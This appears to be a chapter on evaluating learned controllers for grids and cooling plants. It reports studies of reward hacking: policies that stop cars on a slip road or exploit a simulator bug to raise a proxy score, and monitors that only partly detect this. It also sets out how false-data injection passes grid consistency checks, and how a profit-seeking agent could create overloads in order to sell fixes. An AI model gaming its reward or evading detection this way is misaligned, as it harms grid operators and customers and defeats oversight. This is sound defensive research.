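To test a claim about surviving stress, a simulator needs to model how switching affects line loads, how often equipment can act, and realistic bad weather and failures. Testing a claim about a wrong objective also requires a model of whatever the objective leaves out. For example, a battery simulator without an ageing model would show no harm from hard cycling, however long it ran.

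### Competitions in keeping a grid running

The best-known stress simulations come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE and its partners started in 2019. Entrants write a controller that keeps a simulated grid supplied, mainly by changing its topology, meaning which lines, generators and loads connect to each other inside the substations. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that its equipment attaches to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other reroutes power at almost no cost, while paying power stations to change their output is expensive. Topology is hard to control because there are so many choices. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible actions at a substation with seven attached elements, and more than 65,000 configurations at some substations in the larger test grids.

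*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that learned controllers got the best results in the competition's first round. The 2020 round, described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), was much harder. Every five minutes of a simulated week, the controller received the complete state of the grid and could act. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which pushed its power onto other lines and could start a cascade. The run ended as soon as any demand went unmet. On the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, entrants did not know the mix of generation in the final test.

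Controllers received a separate score for each of the 24 test weeks: −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for surviving as long as a controller that does nothing, 80 for surviving the whole week, and up to 20 more for also reducing operating costs. The winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 59.26 on robustness and 51.06 on adaptability, while a rule-based program written by the organisers scored about 25 on robustness.

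The runner-up on adaptability scored 49.32 without any learning. When the grid was in trouble, it simulated a list of 200 useful switching actions and chose from the results. The top ten controllers on both tracks, learned or not, simulated candidate actions before taking one. The learned controllers' scores therefore measure their proposals combined with a simulation check. That check had an advantage over one in a control room because it used the same kind of power-flow calculation as the test itself, whereas a control room's model of its grid contains errors.

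There were nine robustness weeks that no controller finished, almost all of them in winter, when demand is high. On adaptability, there were seven such weeks, all with 27% or 32% renewable energy. The training data went up to 30%, so some of these failures came with only a small distribution shift. Entrants had sent over 2,700 submissions to the practice test, and one team scored ten points lower on the hidden final test. A controller that developers have repeatedly tuned against the same scenarios needs to be tested on new ones before its score counts as evidence.

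### Learned controllers against simple rules

RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues built with staff from the French, British and German grid operators, provides 39 standard tasks of this kind on seven base grids. The table shows the results for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the easiest version of four topology tasks. Survival is the fraction of a simulated month that the grid stays up. In the middle column, a rule keeps the controller idle while every line is below 95% of its capacity. In the last column, a rule returns the grid to its original layout during these periods.

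| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A one-sentence rule more than doubled survival on several of these grids, but the best result on the larger ones was still under nine days out of thirty. Short training may partly explain the low scores, because Marchesini and colleagues stopped every run after 48 hours. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), an earlier comparison over 30 random seeds, also found that returning to the original layout raised scores significantly. So did a strategy based on the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one component. Only a handful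 of the paper's 24 scenarios had a controller that survived to the end.

Results from 2026 are much better on the smallest grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, a method for board games that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. When a line came close to its limit, their controller simulated up to 250 continuations before acting. On the 14-substation grid, it survived 98.43% of a four-week run. A controller that did nothing survived 10.5%, and plain PPO with switching actions survived 40.3%. DQN, an older learning algorithm, survived 1.1%, or about seven hours, so learned switching can be far worse than no switching. The leading figures are averages of the peak results from four training runs, so they show each version at its best.

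Most of that success seems to come from the search, since a version with no learned guidance reached 89.5%, compared with 92.8% for the standard configuration. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs simple domain rules to produce a reliable controller.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested one method on three grids, and its performance fell quickly as grid size increased. Their controller uses a neural network to shortlist the actions predicted to leave the lines least loaded, and a trained policy picks from that shortlist. On 14 substations it survived the full week, as did a program that simulates every action one step ahead. On 36 substations it earned 94.6% of that program's reward and took about a two-hundredth of the time per decision. On 118 substations, with an opponent that could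 disconnect up to three lines at once, it lasted an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, or about a day and a half. Plain PPO lasted nine hours, and a specialised program adapted from a competition winner lasted two and a half days. Each average covers five test weeks, so small differences mean little, but none of the controllers came close to lasting a week on the largest grid.

The 118-substation case is also small compared with real networks. Marchesini and colleagues note that transmission operators' models can have thousands of buses, although *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the 118-substation case real-size.

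### What a survival score leaves out

Surviving a simulated month is itself a proxy for good operation. Marchesini and colleagues found that successful controllers tended to reconfigure the grid actively, and they point out that engineers disagree about how often a substation can switch its equipment without wearing it out. A controller could therefore get a near-perfect survival score by wearing out the breakers, just as the fleet controller could keep its bills low by wearing out the batteries.

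Developers may not pursue the missing aims even if the score includes them. No team in the 2020 competition won any of the points for lower costs. The 2023 organisers made carbon emissions a key objective, according to Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), written by one of that year's winners. Training has tended to go better with fewer aims. Zetto and colleagues got their best result with a reward that measures only survival, and survival fell to about 56% when the reward combined several goals. If survival is the only published result, developers have a reason to leave out the other aims.

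Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO with explicit constraints on overloads or on lost supply, using penalties that adjust during training. On the 14-substation grid, it survived for less time than ordinary PPO and had worse overloads. They suspect the constrained problem was too hard for the algorithm to optimise.

The simulator also leaves out parts of the physical and operational problem. Its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. It lets a line stay overloaded for a few steps before disconnecting it, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. It lets the controller attach any element to either busbar, which real substations do not always allow. Operators must be able to withstand the loss of any single component, but the simulator tests outages at random, so a controller can score well because the most damaging outage never occurred.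 *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes the learning work in this field as steady-state control. A steady-state calculation assumes that the grid settles after each action, so it cannot detect a switching sequence that sets off a fast oscillation.

### A wrong proxy planted on purpose

The grid benchmarks test how well a controller optimizes its score. To test what happens when the score is wrong, researchers have to define two objectives, train the controller on one and measure its performance on the other. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first systematic test of this kind. It used nine pairs of proxy and true rewards in four simulators, covering road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game.

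In the main traffic experiment, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A learned policy controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which sounds like the same aim. For $n$ cars that travel a distance $d$ at speeds $v_i$, the two quantities are

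$$\text{average speed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i, \qquad \text{average commute} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d}{v_i}$$

If one car stops, the average speed falls by at most that car's share, but the average commute grows for as long as the car waits. Suppose 20 cars each drive 1 km at 20 m/s, which takes 50 seconds. If one car waits on the slip road and the other 19 can then drive at 22 m/s, the average speed rises to 20.9 m/s. But if the waiting car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average commute rises to 73 seconds.

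In the experiment, small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the slip road, so that the far more numerous cars on the motorway never had to brake. A cooling controller scored on average comfort across many rooms could similarly raise its score by leaving one room uncomfortable, if there is a limit to how low a single room's score can fall.

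Pan and colleagues varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine pairs of proxy and true rewards, optimising the proxy led to low true reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, which they call a phase transition. Tests on a series of smaller networks would have given little warning, because the true reward fell sharply once the behaviour changed.

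Increasing other capabilities had similar effects. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the video game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. An infrastructure operator who approves a controller and later retrains it, enlarges it or gives it finer control over a valve cannot assume the original approval is still valid.

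Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases where the proxy did harm. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation across 30 runs of a policy, and it was negative only in the merging experiment with average speed. A proxy can track the true objective closely across ordinary behaviour and still be hackable, meaning that some policy improves one while harming the other. Even if years of records show low energy bills alongside healthy equipment, they are therefore weak evidence that minimising the bill is safe.

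The researchers chose the nine pairs of proxy and true reward, and none involved a power grid or cooling plant, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often proxies fail in practice. Four of the wrong proxies did no measurable harm. In one of these four, the proxy rewarded a simulated plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and also scored more. Some policies in that game found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing. A hand-written controller would be unlikely to encounter such a bug, but training favors any behavior that earns a high reward, including behavior that exploits errors in the simulator.

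### Detecting the wrong objective

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave the monitor a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable but not the best possible. The monitor compared the two policies' actions in the same situations and flagged large differences. In a plant, the existing conventional controller could serve as the trusted policy.

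The table shows the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. One monitor averages the difference in actions over a run, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The other takes the spread between the largest and smallest difference, measured by the Hellinger distance.

| Fault in the proxy | Average difference | Spread of differences |
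|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Each monitor did well on some faults and little better than guessing on at least one. The figures are rough because each row is based on only 10 to 23 policies, and one of the researchers labelled them using the true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. A more basic problem is that an operator buys a learned controller because it acts differently from the old one, and measuring that difference does not show whether it is an improvement or a fault.

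In a larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 test environments, including games and simulated robots, and ran a system of six detectors on them. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes. In this labelled set, 78.4% of the episodes that the system flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and it found 81.7% of all the real cases.

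An operator could not reproduce this result in a plant, because two of the six detectors need the true reward as an input. One flags changes in the ratio between proxy and true reward, and the other flags drops in their correlation. The other four flag odd reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high or low scores, and tampering with the code that calculates the reward. An operator could use these four, but they compare behaviour with what was normal earlier, so they would miss a fleet controller that had cycled its batteries too hard from the first day.

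The proportion of alarms that are false would also change in real use. If a fifth of the labelled episodes were real cases, the published figures would imply that the system flags about 5.6% of harmless episodes. The same system would then be right in about 13% of its alarms at a plant where only one day in a hundred involved a real case.

Engineers can also run an evaluator stress test, which examines the program that calculates the score. They change something that should not matter if the behaviour is really good, score the behaviour again, and see whether its advantage disappears. In related controlled experiments, Shihab and colleagues varied the reward and found that the frequency of hacking depended on how often the reward arrived and how closely it matched the true objective. On the battery street, the company could score the same charging records with a second ageing model. Changing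 the ageing model reversed Vemula and Gajula's ranking of two policies. The company would not need to know the true wear to run this test, but the test can only reveal faults on which the versions of the score disagree. If both ageing models ignored heat, a controller that overheats the batteries would pass.

### More operators with wider choices

A grid has many operators, and a controller that works well alone may behave badly among others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) examined how performance changes as more operators adopt AI in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review. In separate modelling of one very cold week in Europe, RAND found that software which trims heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

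The model is a game between generators, which pay to produce power, and load aggregators, companies that earn money by supplying groups of customers. Every operator also pays a heavy penalty when total supply and demand do not match. At each step, the program cuts off some operators from communication at random and then picks one operator to reconsider its choice. If that operator can communicate, it chooses action $a$ with probability

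$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{T u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff from the action, $T$ sets how strongly the operator favours high payoffs, and the sum runs over every action on its menu. Operators with AI can choose from the full menu. Operators without it can only choose actions close to their current one.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 adopters of each type. They measured the combined welfare of all operators on a scale where the best outcome was near zero. With few adopters, welfare rose steadily and ended at about −15,000 on average. With more adopters, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a stable bad outcome of about −4.5 million. When every operator was limited to nearby actions, welfare settled at about −970,000. They also gave AI operators faster decisions, more reliable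 communication or a stronger preference for the best action, and none of these changes caused the collapse.

Their explanation is that an operator occasionally makes a poor choice, and a wide menu allows a much larger mistake. The next operator to act may be unable to correct it because it is the wrong type, is too limited to make a big enough response, or also chooses badly. Operators restricted to small steps make small mistakes, which others can easily offset. In RAND's public summary, by contrast, operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The model does not represent such confusion, and in the working paper the operators without AI steady the system.

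The choice rule may contribute to the result, because adding inferior actions makes the operator more likely to choose one. Suppose the best action is worth 0, every other action is worth −1, and $T = 5$. With two inferior actions available, the operator picks one of them 1.3% of the time. With a hundred, it does so 40% of the time, although the probability of each relative to the best action is unchanged. In the working paper's model, actions far from the balance between supply and demand carry larger penalties, so the effect would be weaker, but a well-trained controller need not choose in this way.

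This study represents AI only through an assumption about the length of a menu of options, and its simulations include no trained controller, overloaded lines or cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, which had not shown two separate outcomes, and they describe their own findings as suggestive. The mechanism is still plausible enough to test with real learned controllers. The remedy is also easy to apply, because a run-time filter can limit how far each setpoint moves in one step, which would have the same effect as the short menu.

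### Who can see the true objective

Pan and colleagues could plot both the proxy and the true reward for every policy, and the dangerous policies stood out because the two curves separated. The operator of a real plant has only the proxy curve, which keeps rising. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that in applications such as traffic control, people may observe the true reward only sporadically or never. They needed the true reward to label policies as good or bad, and they scored their monitors against those labels.

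The "true" reward in a simulator is also just a formula, and people can disagree with it. In the insulin experiment, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, chosen because a poorer patient might prefer the cheaper plan. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure, though a patient who could afford the insulin might well call it a success. If an aim is missing from both formulas, the simulation shows no harm when a controller fails to meet it.

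An operator can still check its acceptance tests by trying them on a controller with a known flaw. The battery company could deliberately train a bad controller in simulation by leaving wear out of its reward, confirm the damage with an ageing model, and then run the controller through the planned acceptance tests. If it passes, a pass by the real controller is no evidence that it limits wear. If the tests catch it, the company has some evidence that they can detect this omission, at least for the kinds of damage in the ageing model. The company could repeat the exercise for outage reserve, fairness between homes and any other aim it can name.

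## Experiments on manipulating learned controllers

A controller can pass every test run without tampering and still do damage if someone falsifies its inputs or changes what it has learned. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five targets for attacks on controllers trained by trial and error: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An attacker could reach these targets in several places on the street of home batteries.

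| Entry point | Example on the battery street |
|---|---|
| Measurements | False voltage readings make an overloaded feeder look as if it has room to spare |
| Training data | Altered records teach the policy that outages never follow storms |
| Reward signal | An altered wear score makes training favour hard cycling |
| Model updates | A changed policy replaces the approved one in every home at once |
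| Communication between sites | A blocked message leaves the batteries unaware of a weather alert |
| Market prices | A manipulated price makes all the batteries charge at the same time |

False measurements do harm only while the attacker keeps access, but a policy trained on altered records or an altered reward stays faulty after the attacker has gone. Retraining on the same records would reproduce the fault. After an unauthorised update, earlier proofs no longer cover the controller, because a verifier's result applies to one fixed set of weights.

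### Why false readings can pass a consistency check

Control centres do check their readings. A transmission grid usually has more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings partly repeat each other and software can look for contradictions. In the simplest model,

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ lists the readings, $x$ is the unknown state of the grid, the matrix $H$ describes how each meter responds to that state, and $e$ is measurement noise. The software finds the estimate $\hat x$ that fits the readings best and calculates the residual $\lVert z - H\hat x\rVert$, the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets high enough to keep false alarms rare.

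Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how an attacker can get past this check. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, restate the argument. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some error $c$ and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes $\hat x + c$, and

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x$$

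The residual is exactly what it was before. If the honest readings raised no alarm, neither do the false ones, however large $c$ is.

For example, suppose a grid has two unknowns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three meters that measure $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The correct readings might be 5, 3 and 2. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 6, the readings contradict each other, because $6 - 3$ is not 2. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 3, the readings are consistent, and the software estimates $x_1$ as 6.

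The attacker needs to know $H$, which depends on which lines are in service and on their reactance, a measure of how strongly each line resists changes in current. They must also be able to alter every reading that $Hc$ affects. For the full alternating-current equations, they also need the latest state estimate. If the attacker's copy of $H$ is out of date, the attack leaves a mismatch, though it may be too small to distinguish from noise.

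Protecting some of the meters can rule out the attack. If $H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ for meters that nobody can alter, the attacker must choose a $c$ with $H_P c = 0$. When the protected meters are enough to determine the state, the only such $c$ is zero. The small example needs two protected meters, and any two will do. If only the third is protected, the attacker can add 1 to both of the others without changing their difference. The standard 14-bus test grid has 54 measurements and 13 unknown angles in the linear model, so 13 well-chosen protected meters would be enough. Chen and colleagues note that protecting meters with encryption and tamper-proof equipment is expensive.

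The check also depends on having more meters than unknowns. On a feeder with equal numbers of each, every set of readings fits some state exactly, so the residual is always zero and an attacker can avoid an alarm without knowing $H$.

### False readings and a voltage controller

A learned controller that acts on false readings can cause real voltage problems. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, measured this on a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, their controller sets the solar inverters, batteries, switchable capacitors and tap changers, which adjust transformer voltage in steps. Its reward penalises voltage deviations, power losses and frequent use of the equipment.

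The simulated attacker has full access to the trained network and can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. It uses the network's calculations to find readings that lead the controller to choose actions with poor expected results. Chung and Zhang tried a single-step version of this attack and a stronger one that refines the false readings over 20 steps. They then retrained the controller with each attack switched on for part of the training, a defence called adversarial training. The table gives average rewards and total voltage violations over 50 simulated days.

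| Controller's training | Reward, honest readings | Reward, single-step attack | Violations, single-step attack | Reward, 20-step attack | Violations, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings only | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| With single-step attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | −10.35 | 257 |
| With 20-step attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | −8.49 | 0 |

Under the 20-step attack, the undefended controller's penalty almost tripled, while the best-defended controller's rose by about a quarter. The defence did not worsen performance on unaltered readings. This may reflect a weak baseline as much as a good defence, since the undefended controller learned slowly and caused 650 violations even with unaltered readings.

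In the first row, the single-step attack reduced the reward more than the 20-step attack did, but the 20-step attack caused far more voltage violations. An engineer who monitored the controller by its reward would therefore have judged the less dangerous attack to be the worse one.

An error of 0.1 is large for this network, because the permitted voltages run only from 0.95 to 1.05. A bus at the upper limit could appear to be at the lower one. Adding a margin of 0.1 to a safety filter would leave no permitted voltage. However, the attacker could shift each reading independently, so the false readings did not have to agree with each other. A consistency check on a well-metered network would catch some of these attacks, so the experiment may overstate the danger on such networks.

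The defence may also be weaker than Chung and Zhang's results suggest, because they tested the retrained controllers only against the two kinds of attack used in training, at the same strength, and only on voltage readings. An attacker could instead falsify the batteries' charge levels or plan an attack that spans several hours. A verifier could in principle check a controller against every false reading within a stated bound, but it would have to handle a network with four layers of 512 neurons.

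The defence also involved frequent switching. The controller trained on 20-step attacks made 8.69 switching operations per hour under the single-step attack and 6.24 under the 20-step one. An attacker might therefore wear out the switches without causing any voltage violations.

### When the attacker also learns

A fixed attack tests only for the weaknesses its designer had in mind. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) proposes training an attacker and a defender at the same time on one simulated grid. Neither is told that the other exists. Each reads its own sensors and controls its own equipment, so it observes the other's actions only as changes in the grid. The aim is to find grid designs in which some defender can keep performance above a failure threshold whatever the attacker does.

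The demonstration used a small medium-voltage grid with four generators, six transformers and six loads. The attacker controlled every tap changer, as if it had exploited a flaw in one type of device. The defender controlled the generators and loads. Both could read all the voltages, and their rewards were based on the mean voltage, with opposite signs. After about 1,900 steps, the attacker had pushed the mean voltage above 1.05 and was holding it there.

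The defender received positive rewards almost as often as the attacker did, so its score gave little sign that it was losing. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the order of moves may explain this, because the program scored each agent right after its own action, when the grid's state was best for that agent. The mean voltage is also a poor summary of a grid's condition, because two buses at 0.90 and 1.10 average 1.00 even though both are outside a 5% limit.

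This was a proof of concept with two very simple agents, and it does not show that an agent controlling tap changers will generally beat one controlling generators. The method is more useful for comparisons. An operator could repeat the contest, giving the attacker control of different equipment each time, to see which equipment a defender can lose control of and still survive.

Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues (2023), in *ANALYSE*, warn that a learning attacker with too few available actions may find no attacks and leave researchers with a false sense of security. Their software therefore connects simulators of a power grid, a communication network and a local market, so that the attacker can combine actions across all three. For example, it could shut a competitor out of the market by flooding the competitor's network connection, and then sell in its place.

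### Profiting from problems on the grid

Grid operators increasingly consider paying local generators, batteries and households to help relieve overloaded lines or correct voltages. *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge* (2020) argues, without testing the idea experimentally, that participants in such a market could cause a problem in order to sell the solution, without breaking into any system. In its example, households synchronise their demand until the local voltage leaves its permitted range. The operator then has to buy reactive power to correct the voltage, and the households share the payment with the generators that supply it. The paper notes that such behaviour is hard to detect or prove.

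A company with a battery fleet could do something similar alone. Suppose a feeder can carry 60 kW, the homes use 40 kW, and the company wants to charge its fleet at 20 kW. There is no overload, and the company earns nothing from the operator. If the company announces a plan to charge at 35 kW, the operator has to buy a reduction of 15 kW. At $0.50 per kW, the company receives $7.50 and then charges at 20 kW, as it would have anyway. The operator can measure how much power the batteries draw, but not how much they would have drawn without the payment.

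A policy trained to maximise profit might find this strategy without anyone intending it. The controller would then be working as designed for its owner but would harm the operator and its customers. Wolgast and colleagues cite earlier studies that found local markets for reactive power vulnerable to profit-driven attacks, and they point out that a learning agent can search for such exploits if its reward is its market profit.

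*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five electricity markets in which each participant's reward is its profit. The experiments found that agents which learn separately can miss profitable strategies that require many of them to change together. The household scheme is one such strategy. Even if independent learners find no way to exploit a simulated market, participants under common control, such as a thousand batteries that one company manages with a single policy, might still find one because they are already coordinated.

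### Defences that keep changing

Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise false data that the ordinary consistency check misses. But an attacker who knows the network can add a further small change of the form $Hc$, so that the readings still pass the consistency check and the network classifies them as normal.

Chen and colleagues tested four fixed defences, two of them forms of adversarial training, against an attacker who keeps probing the latest version of the detector. On honest readings and ordinary false data, the defences were right between 89.5% and 98.9% of the time. On all three test grids, they detected 0% of the adaptive attacker's attacks. These were detectors, not controllers, so the result does not carry over directly to Chung and Zhang's voltage controller. It does show that a good score against the attacks used in training may be a poor guide to performance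 against an adaptive attacker.

Moving-target defence is meant to make the attacker's knowledge outdated. Chen and colleagues replace the single detector with ten varied ones that vote, and they renew these detectors regularly. They also change the grid itself, using devices that adjust the reactance of some lines and so change $H$.

In the three-meter example, suppose the adjustment makes the third meter read $0.8(x_1 - x_2)$. The old attack still adds 1 to the first and third readings, but the third should now rise by only 0.8. This leaves a mismatch of 0.2, which the check may not detect amid the noise. A larger adjustment makes the attack easier to detect, but it also makes the grid more expensive to run.

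| Defence, 14-bus grid | Attacks detected | Preparation time | Rise in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voting detectors, six with adversarial training | 94.2% | 3,832 s | none |
| Large reactance changes with the ordinary check | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Small reactance changes with ten detectors, one with adversarial training | over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

The combination is cheap and effective, but the attacker in this test knew only the original detector and the old line settings. The attacker that defeated the fixed defences knew the current ones. The result therefore depends on the operator changing the settings before an attacker can learn them. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, expect this to require a change every few hours. They did not test an attacker who can access the system that chooses the new settings.

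In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) tested their moving-target defence against an attacker that learns. Their method shuffles the labels that identify which sensor each reading came from, and the control centre then restores the correct order, so false data aimed at one sensor ends up on another. If an attack on the first and third meters of the small example lands on the second and third, the readings become 5, 4 and 3, and the check fails. The attack could also land by chance on the first and second, giving readings of 6, 4 and 2, which are consistent and pass the check.

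The defender is a learned policy that selects how many sensors to shuffle, and which ones, every few seconds. Haider and colleagues trained an attacker against this defender, retrained the defender, and then trained the attacker again. The attacker could observe the share of sensors the defender had last shuffled, but not the new labels. In the table, a stealthy attack hits its intended sensor and escapes detection, and the error is the difference between recovered and true readings at the attacked sensors.

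| Grid | Stealthy attacks, prepared attacks | Stealthy attacks, learning attacker | Error, prepared attacks | Error, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 15% | 38% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 32% | 58% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5% | 21% |

The defence held up when judged by stealthy attacks, and it improved on the two larger grids, but the errors in the recovered data grew on every grid. Haider and colleagues give the largest increase as 2.6 times, although their figures for the 118-bus grid imply about 4.1 times. The pattern probably arose because the attacker's reward gave more weight to damaging the data than to avoiding detection. Detecting an attack does not restore the true readings, and a controller still has to act on some data until they are restored.

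The shuffling can also backfire, because the fastest way to restore the order relies on a secret key that an attacker could steal. The sensors' data collector and the control centre share this key. On the 14-bus grid, 30.6% of attacks were stealthy without shuffling, but 46.2% were stealthy when a fifth of the sensors were shuffled and the attacker had the key. A slower method predicts the readings and needs no key, but the trained defender used the key for most of the shuffled sensors. Haider and colleagues have not yet measured how the mixed system performs when the key is stolen.

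They also ran the defence on a real-time simulator with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones. It neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames, or 84.8%. Neither this study nor Chen and colleagues' study measured how a learned controller would have responded to the readings that got through.

### Damage that raises no alarm

In all of these experiments, the attacker was after something that somebody measures, such as a voltage, a state estimate or a profit. An attacker who wants to harm an unmeasured part of the operator's objective has an easier task. If battery wear is added to the state $x$ and no meter responds to it, its column in $H$ contains only zeros. Changing the real wear by $c$ then gives

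$$Hc = 0$$

so every reading stays as it was. The attacker has nothing to falsify, and protecting or shuffling the existing meters makes no difference.

The attacker may still leave traces, because wearing out the batteries by hard cycling changes the power flowing in and out of each one. But if the company monitors only the feeder's total, one battery's charging can cancel another's discharging, leaving only a small loss of energy. That loss would not trigger an alarm set to ignore normal variation in the bills.

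Attack experiments can miss this kind of harm for the same reason. Chung and Zhang's attacker looked for readings that led to actions the controller rated badly. Those ratings come from the controller's reward, so an attack built on them does not target damage that the reward leaves out. A controller could pass such a test with no loss of reward and still be easy to manipulate into damaging the batteries.

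A company can widen the search by rewarding a simulated attacker for battery wear, as predicted by an ageing model, and penalising it for every alarm it triggers. If the attacker learns to damage the batteries without triggering alarms, the company knows which extra measurement it needs. A cycle counter in each battery would be an obvious choice, provided the fleet's software cannot alter it.

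## Field trials in buildings and data centres

In a field trial, a learned controller runs real equipment, so the result doesn't depend on how closely a simulator resembles the plant. Few controllers are tested this way. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, sorted 28 studies of data-centre control by where the researchers had tested their methods. Eighteen relied on simulation or replayed records, five were analyses or measurement studies with no controller running, and five used real infrastructure, three of them in a working facility. These counts are rough because one person sorted the studies from their abstracts. For heating and cooling in buildings, Ullah and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Al Sayed and others, which found that under a quarter of studies had tested a controller in a real building. The published trials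 may also make the technology look better than it is, since companies keep many results private and have little reason to publish a failure.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a recommendation system for cooling Google's data centres (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Staff decided whether to follow each recommendation. The system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

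In August 2018 Google announced that software now directly controlled cooling at several sites. Every five minutes the software collects readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picks the actions predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks those actions, as ITWeb reported from the announcement. Savings began at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*.

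These are Google's own figures. The seasons changed over the nine months, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from learning. The 40% and 30% figures may also have different baselines, so they do not show that the software did worse without people. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), a separate Google study, reports that a controller with a model fitted to data could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours.

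### The 2022 cooling trial

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, adapted the data-centre algorithm to two commercial sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In such a plant, chillers move heat from the water that cools the building to a second water loop, called the condenser loop. Cooling towers then release the heat outdoors, partly by evaporation. Demand for cooling changed more often at these sites than in a data centre, and the software had to manage several chillers.

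Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose values for up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps to run. Each decision took four steps:

1. The software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every fixed limit on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different starting point, predicted the power use over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach.
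3. The software discarded every combination that seemed likely to break a limit.
4. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted power use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

For a measurement with an upper limit $u$, let $\mu_c$ be the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c$ their standard deviation. A combination survived the third step only if

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$$

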